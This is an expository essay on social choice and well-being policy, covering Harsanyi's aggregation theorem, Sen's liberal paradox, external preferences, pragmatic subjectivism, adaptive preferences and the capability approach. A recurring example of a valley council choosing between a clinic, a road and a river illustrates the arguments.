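Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen without relying on vagueness. They imagine an observer who already has a separate measure of each person's well-being and ranks risk-free outcomes by adding up these measures, as Bentham would. They assume that the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, the ranking must then also follow a weighted sum of the utilities that people reveal in choosing between lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if people's levels of well-being can vary independently enough, the two sums can give the same ranking only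 if the observer's measure for each person differs from that person's lottery-based utility only in its zero and unit.

The cautious member of group 3 shows why this is plausible. They would rather have the clinic for certain than a 60% chance of the river. An observer who scored the clinic at 4 and the river at 10 and maximised expected well-being would choose the gamble against that person's wishes, even if nobody else were affected. An observer more cautious about the total might avoid this mistake for one person, but the proof shows that no such adjustment works for everyone.

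So a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises has good reason to accept his measure of utility. Someone who thinks caution can lead people to choose what is worse for them will reject one of those premises, the Pareto principle, because they think it fails under risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree that this is a serious objection.

### Where do the weights come from?

Even if we accept Harsanyi's utilities, the theorem does not show how much weight to give each person. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, explains how the weights depend on the premises. Requiring only that society be indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent allows some weights to be negative. The Pareto principle in Harsanyi's third premise makes them all positive. For a given social ranking and choice of utility scales, the ratios between the weights are fixed if, for each person,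 there are two lotteries between which that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. But different social rankings that meet the same premises can have different ratios.

Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason to add the scores, but it does not settle how much each group's points should count, which was the council's original problem. In the valley, the clinic wins if each group's weight is 1, jobs wins if group 2's weight is 2, and the river wins if group 3's weight is 3. All three rankings meet Harsanyi's premises.

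d'Aspremont and Mongin get equal weights by adding a condition called anonymity, which requires that swapping two people's utilities makes no difference to how good an outcome is. But a swap is only fair if the numbers are on a common scale. If a 10 for one person represents a saved life and a 10 for another represents a shorter walk to work, treating the two numbers alike does not treat the two people alike.

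Harsanyi had his own argument for equal weights. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, he holds that a person taking an impartial view should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. Under expected utility theory, that person would choose the option with the highest average utility. Rawls used a similar device but thought people in that position would protect themselves by choosing what was best for the worst off. In Harsanyi's version, the impartial person still has to judge whether it is better to be a member of group 1 with the clinic or a member of group 2 with the road. That judgment is an interpersonal comparison, so the argument cannot replace such comparisons.

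### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's lotteries have known probabilities. In real decisions, people often disagree about the probabilities, and then even a unanimous preference can be misleading, as in List's example of the two duellists. Suppose each values winning at 10, losing at −20 and not fighting at 0. If each thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, each calculates the duel's expected value as 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so both want to fight. But the duel is worth fighting only for someone with more than a two-thirds chance of winning, and they cannot both have that. They agree to fight only because they want opposite results and have opposite beliefs about who will win.

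Economists call this spurious unanimity. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue that society should defer to people's tastes but not necessarily to their beliefs about facts, which evidence can show to be wrong. Their argument is a convincing reason not to treat the duellists' agreement as proof that the duel would be an improvement, but it doesn't settle whether anyone may stop them.

Spurious unanimity is also a problem for Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose each person has their own exact probabilities, tastes are varied enough, and society follows both expected utility theory and the Pareto principle. Society can then give weight to everyone's tastes only if everyone has the same probabilities. Eric Danan and colleagues found in 2016 that this requirement is weaker if people consider a range of probabilities plausible and prefer one option to another only when it is at least as good under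 every probability in their range. Society can then give weight to everyone's tastes as long as the ranges share at least one probability.

### Revising the Pareto principle

People who consider a range of probabilities will sometimes be unable to compare two options. The ordinary Pareto principle places no constraint on society's judgment when this happens. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) consider a principle that can, which they call Pareto\*. It requires that if nobody judges one option to be at least as good as another, society must not do so either.

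They use an example to show that this is not as harmless as it sounds. A reform would bring Ann 30 and Bob −70 if events turn out one way, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 if they turn out the other way. The status quo gives both 0. Both think the chance of the first outcome could be anything from 20% to 80%. At 80%, Ann would expect to gain 10 from the reform, so she does not judge the status quo to be at least as good. Bob does not either, because he would expect to gain 10 at 20%. By Pareto\*, society must not judge the status quo to be at least as good as the reform, even though the reform is certain to produce a combined loss of 40.

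This agreement is spurious even though Ann and Bob have the same range of beliefs, because each relies on a different part of that range. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when tastes are varied enough, Pareto\* lets society give weight to more than one person's tastes only if those people all assign the same exact probability to each event. Otherwise, society must follow one person's tastes alone.

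Danan and colleagues had already proposed applying the ordinary Pareto principle only where people agree about how good the outcomes are. Under this restriction, society must add up people's tastes using some set of weights, and its beliefs must lie within the range of individual beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura restrict Pareto\* in the same way and find that it also requires more of society's beliefs. If we pick any one plausible belief from each person, society must hold some weighted average of them as one of its own beliefs.

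Suppose Ann and Bob would now both gain 30 from the reform if things go well and lose 70 if they go badly. The reform is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 70%. Ann thinks the chance is between 60% and 80%, and Bob thinks it is between 20% and 30%, so neither judges the reform at least as good as the status quo. Under the 2016 rule, society could still adopt 80% as its only estimate and go ahead. The new condition prevents this by requiring society to also consider some estimate between Bob's 30% and Ann's 60%.

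Restricting the principle to people with the same tastes might discard too many genuine agreements. Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu proposed in 2021 that an agreement should count if everyone would still agree if they held anyone else's beliefs. The duellists fail this test, since each would refuse to fight if he accepted the other's estimate, but people whose tastes differ only a little could pass it. Kurata and Nakamura extend the test to people with ranges of beliefs and prove that it leads to the same rules as the restriction to common tastes, so the restriction seems less severe than it did at first.

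Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, consider people who know the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. A resident torn between health and custom might have one set of utilities that favours the clinic and another that favours the river, and would prefer an option only if both sets supported it. In this setting, Pareto\* requires that for every way of picking one set of utilities from each person, society must have a set that is a weighted sum of them. The council could not simply ignore a resident's set of utilities that favours the river. If all the residents were torn in the same way, the ordinary Pareto principle and Pareto\* together would require the council to be torn in that way too.

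If society respects people's doubts, it may therefore be unable to rank some options. Suppose nobody in the valley can compare the clinic with the river. Under Pareto\*, society must not judge either to be at least as good as the other, so its ranking cannot be complete. The council would need some other way to decide what to build.

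## Should preferences about how other people live be counted?

A resident of the valley may have preferences about her neighbours' lives as well as her own. She may want them to see a doctor or to keep up the river ceremonies. Weak Pareto, the condition in Arrow's theorem that society must follow a unanimous preference, applies to these preferences like any others, so it can conflict with personal freedom, as Sen showed in 1970.

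### One book and two readers

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) describes two men who could read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a sexually explicit novel. The first, the prude, would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The second, the lewd, would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy even more the thought of the prude reading it and being shocked.

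| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | No one reads |

1. "No one reads" and "prude reads" differ only in what the prude does. If that is his own business, society must rank "no one reads" higher, as he does.
2. "Lewd reads" and "no one reads" differ only in what the lewd does, so society must rank "lewd reads" higher.
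3. Both men prefer "prude reads" to "lewd reads", so by weak Pareto society must too.

The result is a cycle, so whatever society chooses overrides either one man's decision about his own reading or a preference that both men share.

Sen proved that no rule can accept every combination of individual rankings, satisfy weak Pareto, avoid cycles and satisfy minimal liberalism all at once. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each have a pair of options that society must rank as they do.

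The proof also works when the two pairs have no option in common. Suppose one person decides how society ranks A and B, and ranks the four options D, A, B, C. Another decides how society ranks C and D, and ranks the four options B, C, D, A. Society must then put A above B and C above D. Everyone prefers B to C and D to A, so society's ranking forms a cycle from A to B to C to D and back to A.

Measuring how much each person would gain avoids Arrow's result but not this one, because minimal liberalism and weak Pareto require certain social rankings whatever else the council knows about people's well-being.

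### Rights as limits and as permitted actions

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argued that Sen had misunderstood rights. In his view, a right lets its holder remove some options from collective choice, rather than settling how society ranks two options. If someone has a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and picks Massachusetts, society can choose only among outcomes in which that person lives there. Likewise, the prude can decide not to read the book and the lewd can decide to read it, which leaves society nothing to choose. This avoids the cycle, but it puts rights before unanimity, because both men would still have preferred the prude to read the book.

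Economists later described rights as rules of a game, which permit the holder to do certain things and forbid others to interfere. *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) illustrates the advantage of this approach with two people who each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first wants their shirts to match, the second wants them to differ, and neither knows the other's preferences. The first would most dislike wearing blue while the second wears white, and the second would most dislike both wearing blue. Each wears white to avoid the outcome they like least. The second person would have preferred to wear blue, given that the first wore white, so on Sen's definition society may have violated his right to choose his shirt, even though nobody stopped him from choosing the blue one.

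This is a convincing objection to Sen's definition of a right, but the conflict with unanimity remains. If each man had his own copy of the book, the prude would leave his unread and the lewd man would read his, though both would prefer the reverse. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for himself whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than they could have been.

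Describing rights only as permitted actions also leaves out motives. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of an employer who fires a worker for being a Muslim. The worker's right to choose a religion forbids firing him because of his religion but does not forbid firing him altogether, so we need to know why the employer fired him to tell whether she violated the right.

### Letting people give up their rights

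Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. Mapping Ignorance's *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (2020) retells one of his examples. Alice would most like to marry Bob, and would rather marry Charlie than stay single. Bob would most like everyone to stay single, but would rather marry Alice than see her marry Charlie. Charlie has no preference. If Bob insists on his right to stay single, Alice will marry Charlie, the outcome Bob likes least, so he has a good reason to waive that right.

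The prude and the lewd could make a contract in which the prude agrees to read the book and the lewd agrees not to. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) defends this solution, arguing that liberals normally let adults make such agreements. Sen objected that it always sacrifices personal rights to people's wish to meddle. Chang replies that each man gives up only his own right, because he cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself.

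Sen also pointed out that the lewd might have no way to make sure that the prude read the book. Chang treats this as a practical difficulty that does not make the bargain undesirable. But enforcing the bargain could require someone to supervise what the prude reads at home, and a liberal might reasonably object to that. People who make similar bargains repeatedly may not need enforcement, because each can refuse to cooperate after the other has cheated. Waiving rights is a good answer for two people who can bargain, but a valley full of residents would find it much harder to reach a unanimous agreement.

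### Limiting the Pareto principle

Sen concluded that society should not always follow a unanimous preference, because it matters why people have the preference and they may not want to act on all their desires. The lewd man might enjoy the prude's discomfort but believe that people should mind their own business, and so refuse the contract. Sen described a "conditional" Pareto principle that takes account of such convictions. If the lewd man, all things considered, would rather leave the prude alone, the two men no longer agree, and the cycle disappears.

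Chang thinks this shows that the ordinary Pareto principle was never in danger, since it should apply to what people prefer all things considered. Sen can still say that both men would be happier if the prude read the book, and that society is right not to pursue this extra happiness. Here they disagree mainly about what to call a preference. Their real disagreement is about what should happen if both men sincerely want the contract. Chang would let them have it, while Sen thinks liberty can sometimes justify rejecting even a unanimous preference.

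Sen hoped that people would learn to respect each other's personal choices. Such respect would prevent some conflicts, but a council cannot rely on it when residents already object to how others live.

### Strong objections and different perspectives

Saari and Petron, in *Negative Externalities and Sen’s Liberalism Theorem*, restrict rights instead of unanimity. They call a decision's effect on someone else a "strong negative externality" if that person ranks the rejected option above the chosen one, with at least one other option in between. They prove that in every cycle of Sen's kind, each person suffers at least one such effect. The prude ranks "no one reads" two places above "lewd reads", so he suffers one when the lewd person decides to read the book, and the lewd person suffers one when the prude refuses to read it.

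If people may decide only when nobody strongly objects to their choice, the cycles disappear. Saari and Petron compare this restriction to laws against loud music, but noise keeps people awake, while the prude only dislikes knowing what someone else is reading. Under this rule, a person who strongly disapproved of a neighbour's religion could remove the neighbour's right to practise it. Adding an option can turn a mild objection into a strong one if the objector ranks it between the other two, even though nobody's feelings have changed. The restriction seems too broad as a general limit on private choices.

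People can also disagree about what is private. In a talk at UC Irvine (2018), the philosopher Hun Chung explained that people who all believe in basic rights may still disagree about who should have which rights. One resident of the valley may see washing in the river as a private matter, while another sees it as polluting a shared sacred place. Some theorists hoped that letting people describe the same situation in different ways would help with the paradox, but Chung proved in *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World* (2018) that rights can still conflict with unanimity.

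Changing the definition of freedom does not obviously help either. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account, people are free when others lack the power to interfere with them at will. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, List finds that this account is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberalism and faces a version of the same paradox.

*A liberal paradox for judgment aggregation* extends the problem to beliefs. Suppose the council lets a doctor decide whether the river water is making people ill, and a biologist decide whether the river is polluted. Both accept that if the water is making people ill, the river is polluted. The doctor thinks the water is making people ill and the river is polluted, while the biologist thinks neither is true. If the council follows each expert on their own question, it must conclude that the water is making people ill and that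 the river is not polluted, which contradicts what both experts accept.

### Dworkin's case against external preferences

The paradox concerns preferences that everyone shares, but when people disagree, a council that adds up their gains must decide whether to count preferences about other people's lives. Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whose mere presence upsets a prejudiced majority. Suppose expelling 100 people would lower each one's well-being by 1,000 units and raise each majority member's by 1 unit. If the majority has more than 100,000 members, expulsion increases total well-being. If the council counted the majority's relief at half its value, expulsion would still increase the total once the majority exceeded 200,000.

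The philosopher R. M. Hare replied that such cases are too unrealistic to test a moral theory. But Chang points to more ordinary cases, such as a vote on racial segregation in which prejudice decides the result.

Ronald Dworkin proposed counting only personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, and excluding external preferences, which concern what other people get. A white applicant to a segregated law school might have a personal preference for segregation because it improved his chances of a place, and an external preference for it because he despised black people. Dworkin would also exclude kinder external preferences, such as a wish for members of one's own group to do well.

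Dworkin thought adding up preferences is attractive because it treats everyone as equals. Two children might need the only dose of a medicine, when one has a large, loving family and the other has nobody. If the family's wishes count, the child with nobody is less likely to get the medicine just because fewer people care. Dworkin called this a form of "double counting". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring these wishes undercounts the people who have them. Each objection assumes a view about which preferences should count.

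Dworkin's deeper argument concerned a Nazi who wants Jews' preferences to count for less. Utilitarianism gives everyone's preferences equal weight, so a utilitarian must regard the Nazi's theory as false, and Dworkin thought it would be inconsistent to treat the Nazi's wish like any other. Chang doubts that this is a strict contradiction, since someone can think a theory false and still count the wishes of people who believe it. But policy would then depend partly on how popular false theories were, which seems a good reason not to count such wishes.

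### Harsanyi's exclusion of malice

Harsanyi at first counted people's concern for their family and friends, but excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought our duties to other people rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt someone else out of spite. He later agreed with Dworkin that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences.

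If the lewd man wants the prude to read the novel only so that he can enjoy the prude's discomfort, Harsanyi's earlier rule would exclude that wish as malicious. The two men would no longer count as agreeing, and the cycle would disappear. But Pattanaik and Xu describe a version in which the lewd man thinks the book is excellent and would like the prude to read it. This wish is not malicious, so the cycle returns, even though both men's rankings are unchanged. Excluding malice therefore does not solve the paradox, though it deals with many of the worst cases.

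### Does excluding preferences take a side?

Some theorists object that excluding preferences because of their content abandons the idea of respecting what people want. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell would count every preference, including objectionable ones. They argue that any measure of social welfare based on more than people's well-being must sometimes rank one option above another even though it leaves everyone worse off. Chang answers that a council could exclude external preferences when people disagree but give priority to a unanimous preference. The council would have to give up some technical conditions that theorists often impose, but it would never reject an option that everyone preferred.

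Dworkin would also exclude personal preferences, which concern people's own lives, when they depend on moral or political beliefs about others. Chang gives the example of environmentalists who find satisfaction in recycling because they think it is right. If that satisfaction did not count, a planner would have a reason to get them to recycle less. Chang proposes counting moral beliefs when they shape what people want for themselves, and excluding them when they concern how others should live. This is an improvement, but someone must still decide which preferences concern a person's own life and which concern other people's. Chang notes that Dworkin never defined a "good". If getting what you want for other people is a good for you, every external preference is also a personal one.

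Many religious people believe that living well includes helping their neighbours to live well, so they will not accept that their own lives and their neighbours' lives are separate matters. An official who excludes their preferences about how their neighbours live is relying on a distinction that they reject, even if the official does not claim that they are wrong about what makes a life good.

People can also care about how others live without meddling. Someone who wants to abolish slavery has a preference about other people, but may be acting from conviction and asking nothing for herself. Dworkin can reply that the enslaved people's own interests already count, and should count in full whether or not anyone else cares. That reply works well when the people concerned are included in the decision, but less well for future generations, whose interests a council may fail to count unless present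 residents speak for them.

### The river

Group 3 wants the council to protect the river for everyone's sake. Its members may mean different things by this. One wants to take part in the ceremonies herself, which is a preference about her own life. Another never goes, but wants her neighbours to go because she thinks they would be healthier and less lonely, which is a preference about their lives. A third wants to live in a community that keeps its customs. He cannot have that life unless other people take part, so his preference seems to be about both his own life and theirs.

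How the council classifies these preferences can change its decision. In the earlier example, in which each group scored the projects from 0 to 10, the clinic got 17 points, jobs 16 and the river 14. Suppose a point means the same for everyone. Suppose also that 3 of group 1's 10 points for the clinic reflect concern for sick people in the other groups, that 4 of group 3's 10 points for the river reflect concern for everyone else, and that all the other points are personal. If the council excludes external preferences, the clinic has 14 points, jobs 16 and the river 10, so jobs wins. The council must apply the same test to every group, including any members of group 2 who want the road for the sake of younger neighbours.

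The council could count what group 3's members would lose from their own lives, including a shared custom they practise, and treat the rest of their case as a judgment about what is good for the valley. If they say the river makes everyone's life better, the council should ask whether that is true instead of adding the strength of their feelings to the total. They may be right even if few people agree with them. But residents who never visit the river may deny that it makes their lives better, and the council needs a standard of well-being to decide whether those residents are mistaken.

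## Whose standard should a policy use when it aims to make people better off?

Suppose an official on the valley's council thinks a good life is mainly a pleasant one. Many members of group 3 think a good life requires keeping faith with the ancestors, and many members of group 1 care most about health. When the official estimates how much each project would improve residents' lives, she could use her own view, an expert's view or the residents' views. The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius argued in 2015 that she should use the residents' views.

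### Pragmatic subjectivism

Haybron and Tiberius argue that, whatever well-being really is, a policy meant to promote it should promote what its intended beneficiaries see as good for them. They call this position pragmatic subjectivism. Such a policy would promote pleasure for a hedonist and excellence for a follower of Aristotle.

"Subjectivism" on its own usually means a theory of well-being in which each person decides what makes their own life go well. Haybron and Tiberius make a claim about policy, so an official could agree with them and still think that some residents are wrong about their own good. Plant takes a similar position in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*. He rejects subjectivism as a theory and is sympathetic to hedonism, but thinks that democratic legitimacy or justice may require us to respect people's views about their own lives.

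The first argument for pragmatic subjectivism is that respect for people requires a policy to be justifiable from the point of view of those it is meant to benefit. Plant describes a painter who is poor and miserable but firmly believes his life is going better than it would as an accountant. If a government pushed him into accountancy because he would be happier, a hedonist could accept that reason, but the painter could not.

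The second argument is that experts are fallible. Haybron and Tiberius think that we could easily be wrong about the nature of well-being even with expert guidance, while people's own values tend not to be radically mistaken. Those values are therefore the best evidence we have about well-being. This argument would no longer hold if somebody discovered the truth about well-being, but the argument from respect still would.

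Haybron and Tiberius want policy to follow people's values, which are more robust than their preferences. Plant discusses an example from Derek Parfit that shows why this matters. Someone wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for a drug that brings neither pleasure nor pain, and always has a supply at hand. If well-being were the total satisfaction of desires, weighted by their strength, this person would be doing very well. But most people, thinking about their lives as a whole, would not want to be addicted. That judgment is closer to what Haybron and Tiberius mean by a value.

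The view also covers only "personal welfare values", the values that people see as bearing on their own well-being. Korva, the student who gives up meat because she thinks factory farming is wrong, values the animals' welfare, but not because it makes her own life better. A policy meant to benefit Korva would therefore not count that value, though the government might have other reasons to protect animals.

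A person's own standard can guide policy only if the person has one. A three-year-old may hate injections and have no view about health. A council can't justify vaccinating her by appealing to her values, so it has to use another standard, such as her parents' or the one she will probably hold as an adult. Adults' standards can also change. Plant imagines someone who was very satisfied with a hard-partying youth at the time but decides in old age that those years went badly. Policymakers who wanted to follow students' own standards would have to choose between what the students think now and what they will think later.

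### Hersch's objections

In *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, Hersch argues that no account of well-being can usefully guide policy without relying on some theory of what well-being is. Hersch considers pragmatic subjectivism the most promising attempt to do without one, but thinks it fails too.

Haybron and Tiberius point out that all the major theories agree on what matters most for most people in practice, such as health, enjoyment and freedom from suffering, and that most people value these things. Hersch replies that if policy kept to such matters, pragmatic subjectivism would be redundant, because the council could pick any theory and reach the same decision. The view would be useful only where the theories disagree, and there it faces two problems.

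One question, which Haybron and Tiberius leave for another occasion, is how to tell personal welfare values from other values. A member of group 3 may value the river ceremonies because they enrich her life, because she owes them to her ancestors, or for both reasons. The council could ask her whether the ceremonies make her own life better, which seems a reasonable first step because the definition depends on what she believes. But she may never have separated the two reasons, and the council couldn't separate them for her without a theory of its own.

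The other problem is how to know when people are mistaken. Suppose a resident thinks refusing all medical treatment is part of living well. If the council assumes residents' values are always right, it has adopted subjectivism as a theory. If it thinks they are sometimes wrong, it needs a standard for telling when. According to Hersch, even the modest claim that people are mostly right requires such a standard.

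This objection is strong against the argument from fallible experts but weaker against the argument from respect, which doesn't depend on people being right. Haybron and Tiberius could rely on respect alone. The council could then say that it had given residents what they regard as good for them, but not that it had made them better off. It would also have to explain why respect covers only some of residents' values. A resident who would rather save the river than live longer might feel slighted by a council that counted only her wish for a long life.

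### Choices as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman also tries to do without a theory of well-being. He treats people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, but only when three assumptions hold:

1. They have true beliefs about the available options.
2. They are competent judges of what is good for them.
3. They are choosing in order to benefit themselves.

Some of the patients surveyed in Denver, for example, chose a better-paid job over the one they expected to make them happier. The third assumption fails if they wanted the money for their children, and the second fails if the high salary distorted their judgment.

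To decide when the assumptions hold, Hausman relies on platitudes, commonplace claims about well-being that people can accept whatever their theory. In *Measuring Well-Being for Public Policy; Doing without Theory* (2016), Hersch objects that this method can justify several measures at once. We might also use platitudes to judge when people's reported satisfaction is good evidence, and that evidence can conflict with the evidence from their choices. Alexandrova (2017), in *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science*, mentions that around the time of the Arab Spring, GDP rose steadily in Egypt and Tunisia while life satisfaction fell steadily. If the assumptions behind both measures seemed to hold, Hausman's account would not show which to believe, and if neither set held, we would have no measure at all. His conditions still help us see when not to trust choices.

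### A compromise between the theories

Since every useful account depends on some theory, Hersch proposes taking one central commitment from each main family of theories. He borrows the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's distinction between the "hard core" of a research programme, which its supporters will not give up, and a "protective belt" of further assumptions, which they can change. For example, a desire theorist may switch from actual to informed desires when someone points out that people want foods they are allergic to, but will not give up the link between well-being and what people favour.

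For the purposes of policy, Hersch defines well-being as "endorsed veridical experiences", where "veridical" means true to reality. The requirement that people experience what benefits them comes from theories such as hedonism, the requirement that they endorse it from desire theories, and the requirement that it really happen from objective list theories. He compares this combination to three friends choosing a sport to watch. One loves ball games, another dislikes physical contact and the third likes team sports, so they settle on volleyball, which is nobody's favourite.

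If a member of group 3 is glad to take part in a ceremony, her experience counts, but any comfort she takes in a false report that the river is clean does not. A scientist also does not benefit from a cure her work made possible if she never hears of it. Hersch finds this conclusion reasonable, though many desire theorists would not.

Hersch does not claim that his account is free of theory, or even true, so he can't be accused of hiding a theory in it. But part of his charge against Haybron and Tiberius seems to apply to him too. Both the clinic and the river would give residents real experiences that they endorse, and his account does not show which experiences matter more. It also has no test for mistaken endorsement. Hersch suspects that the best measure will be an index with one component for each of the account's three requirements. But if officials added the components together, a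 high score for pleasant experience could make up for a complete lack of endorsement, even though the account requires all three. Hersch leaves the choice of a measure to later work.

He might reply that policy needs less agreement than philosophy. In *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy*, Hersch argues that governments can ignore many disputes because they deal with groups rather than individuals, and leave much of private life alone. Suppose a woman wants to buy her husband a birthday present, but choosing one makes her very anxious. A desire theorist and a hedonist may disagree about whether buying it is good for her, but no government needs to settle the question. Hersch admits that other disputes remain. If most people have no wish to spend time outdoors, a national park may look like a waste of money on a desire theory and a good investment on an objective list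 theory. The dispute over the valley's river is one of these.

Alexandrova doubts that we need one general standard. She wants philosophers to work out what well-being means in the different circumstances of people and communities. A standard for young children, for instance, could differ from one for people with a chronic illness. In her earlier discussion of objectivity, she gives researchers three rules: uncover the value judgments in their measures, check whether their results depend on disputed ones, and consult the relevant parties. Under these rules, the people concerned have a say, but researchers need not assume that they are always right.

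Hersch agrees that most officials can manage with a standard for their own field. A health minister may not have to compare the benefits of hospitals with those of schools. But a prime minister who divides a budget between them has to, if the aim is to improve people's lives overall. The valley's council has to make the same kind of comparison between health, income and custom.

### When people get used to very little

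In one of Aesop's fables, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to illustrate adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wishes to what they can get, usually without noticing.

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum apply the idea to deprivation and discrimination. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) argues that women's preferences have often adjusted to their second-class status, so a government that asks only what people want and how satisfied they are will be biased towards the status quo. Suppose the women of a village have never been to school and rate their lives at 7 out of 10. A school opens, their daughters learn what other women can do, and as adults the daughters rate their lives at 6. A council that judged by these ratings would conclude that the school had done harm.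 Nussbaum therefore thinks a theory of justice must make claims about what people are owed that are partly independent of their current preferences.

This problem affects pragmatic subjectivism less than it affects satisfaction surveys, because people can be content without something and still value it. The mothers might rate their lives at 7 and also say that education matters. But values can adapt too, and if a woman has come to believe that a good wife has no use for education, asking about her values will not reveal what she is missing.

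However, an adapted preference is not necessarily bad. A runner who injures her knee and learns to love chess has also adjusted her wishes to what she can get, and most people would think her sensible. To explain why the wife's case is different, we need some view of what is good for people or what they are owed. Adaptive preferences are a good reason to doubt reports of contentment, but they don't show which outside standard to use.

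Critics worry that talk of adaptive preferences gives officials an excuse to ignore poor people, especially poor women. An official who assumes that a woman's wishes are distorted can dismiss anything she says. The official may also misread her choices. A wife who eats only what her husband leaves may already want more food but fear that he will throw her out if she asks. In that case she needs a safer alternative, because teaching her self-respect would not remove the danger.

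The philosopher Serene Khader tries to keep the idea while avoiding this danger. She thinks we should be suspicious of preferences that people formed in bad conditions and that conflict with their basic flourishing. But she denies that such preferences show that people can't run their own lives. She thinks suspicion gives outsiders a reason to find out more and discuss possible changes with the people concerned, not to decide for them.

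### What people would want if they knew more

A standard might seem less alien to people if it came from their own wishes, corrected for ignorance. A man with a nut allergy who orders a dish without knowing that it contains nuts presumably would not want it if he knew. A waiter who stops him is respecting what he wants, and the man can confirm this as soon as he hears the reason.

It is harder to say what the man who has lived in a monastery since childhood would want if he were fully informed. Becoming informed might mean reading about life outside, or living there for a year. After a year he might want to stay outside because he had learned what he was missing, or because he had lost the habits that made monastic life rewarding. Someone has to decide how much experience counts as being informed, and whether to correct only his factual beliefs or also the effects of his upbringing. Each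 extra correction gives whoever decides more influence over the answer.

Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that rulers can ignore what people actually want by claiming to speak for their "real" selves. An official who says that residents would agree with her if they were better informed may be right, but the residents can't prove her wrong by disagreeing.

Sen's approach depends on a milder kind of idealisation. He thinks people should have the freedom to live in ways they have reason to value, and should work out what those ways are by scrutinising their values. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that this procedure can't avoid perfectionist assumptions, even though Sen wants to leave open which values people will end up with. Such assumptions could enter through the scrutiny itself, since counting only values that survive critical reflection puts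 people who think faith should not be questioned at a disadvantage.

The safest way to use idealised preferences is probably to give people better information and then ask them again. If some residents oppose the clinic because they have heard that its vaccines cause infertility, the council can show them the evidence and hold another vote. This leaves the final judgment with the residents, but it does not help when people can't get the relevant experience or don't want it.

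### Paternalism

A council that overrode residents' judgment for their own good would be paternalistic. John Stuart Mill thought society should leave adults free to act as they wish when their conduct affects only themselves. Hersch points out that liberal democracies do not follow this rule, since most people accept seat-belt laws. Hersch also argues that any policy that aims to promote well-being is inherently paternalistic.

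That seems too strong. If residents value health, a council that builds a clinic nobody has to use isn't overriding anyone's judgment about their own good. Pragmatic subjectivism makes paternalism less common by letting people set the goal, but it doesn't rule paternalism out. A driver may value her safety and still dislike wearing a seat belt. A law that makes her wear one overrides her judgment about how to reach her own goal. Banning the river ceremonies because people catch cold at them would replace the participants' goal with someone else's, which is harder to justify.

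Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend what they call libertarian paternalism, which steers people towards better choices without removing any options. A cafeteria can put fruit before cake, for example, because people tend to take the first dessert they see. Hersch gives two reasons to doubt that keeping every option open is enough to make interference acceptable. The quality of people's options may matter more than the number. And, as Hausman and Brynn Welch argue, a government could use subliminal messages to make people brush their teeth. This would remove no options but seems more sinister than many ordinary rules, perhaps because people can't notice the messages and so can't resist them.

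Hersch thinks the limits of acceptable interference depend partly on what voters will tolerate, and that they change over time. In 1997, for example, Oregon became the first American state to legalise physician-assisted suicide. But voters' tolerance is weak evidence that a policy is justified, since a majority may be happy to interfere with a minority.

### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal

Nussbaum and Sen want policy to give people more than contentment without dictating how they live. Their capability approach measures well-being by what people are really able to do and be. Sen calls what a person manages to do or be "functionings". A capability is a real opportunity to achieve one. Someone who fasts for religious reasons and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting has the capability to be well nourished.

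Capabilities differ from resources, because a person in a wheelchair may need more money than others to get around equally well. They also differ from legal rights. Nussbaum notes that many women have a legal right to take part in politics but risk violence if they leave the house. Securing their capability to take part means removing that threat while leaving them free not to vote. This partly answers the worry about disrespect, since a woman who is content with her life can ignore a new opportunity.

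A government still has to decide which capabilities to protect. Nussbaum thinks that Sen's appeal to freedom is too vague to help, because some freedoms are trivial, some are harmful and some limit others. She therefore proposes a list of ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, which includes planning one's own life
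- affiliation with other people
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's environment

Nussbaum holds that a society is not fully just, however rich it is, unless it guarantees every citizen all ten capabilities up to some threshold. She derives the list from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity, and says it also draws on discussions across many cultures. One objection is that her idea of dignity includes people's power to define their own lives. If so, we can't say what a dignified life requires without asking them, and the idea might support a fair procedure for choosing a list rather than any particular list.

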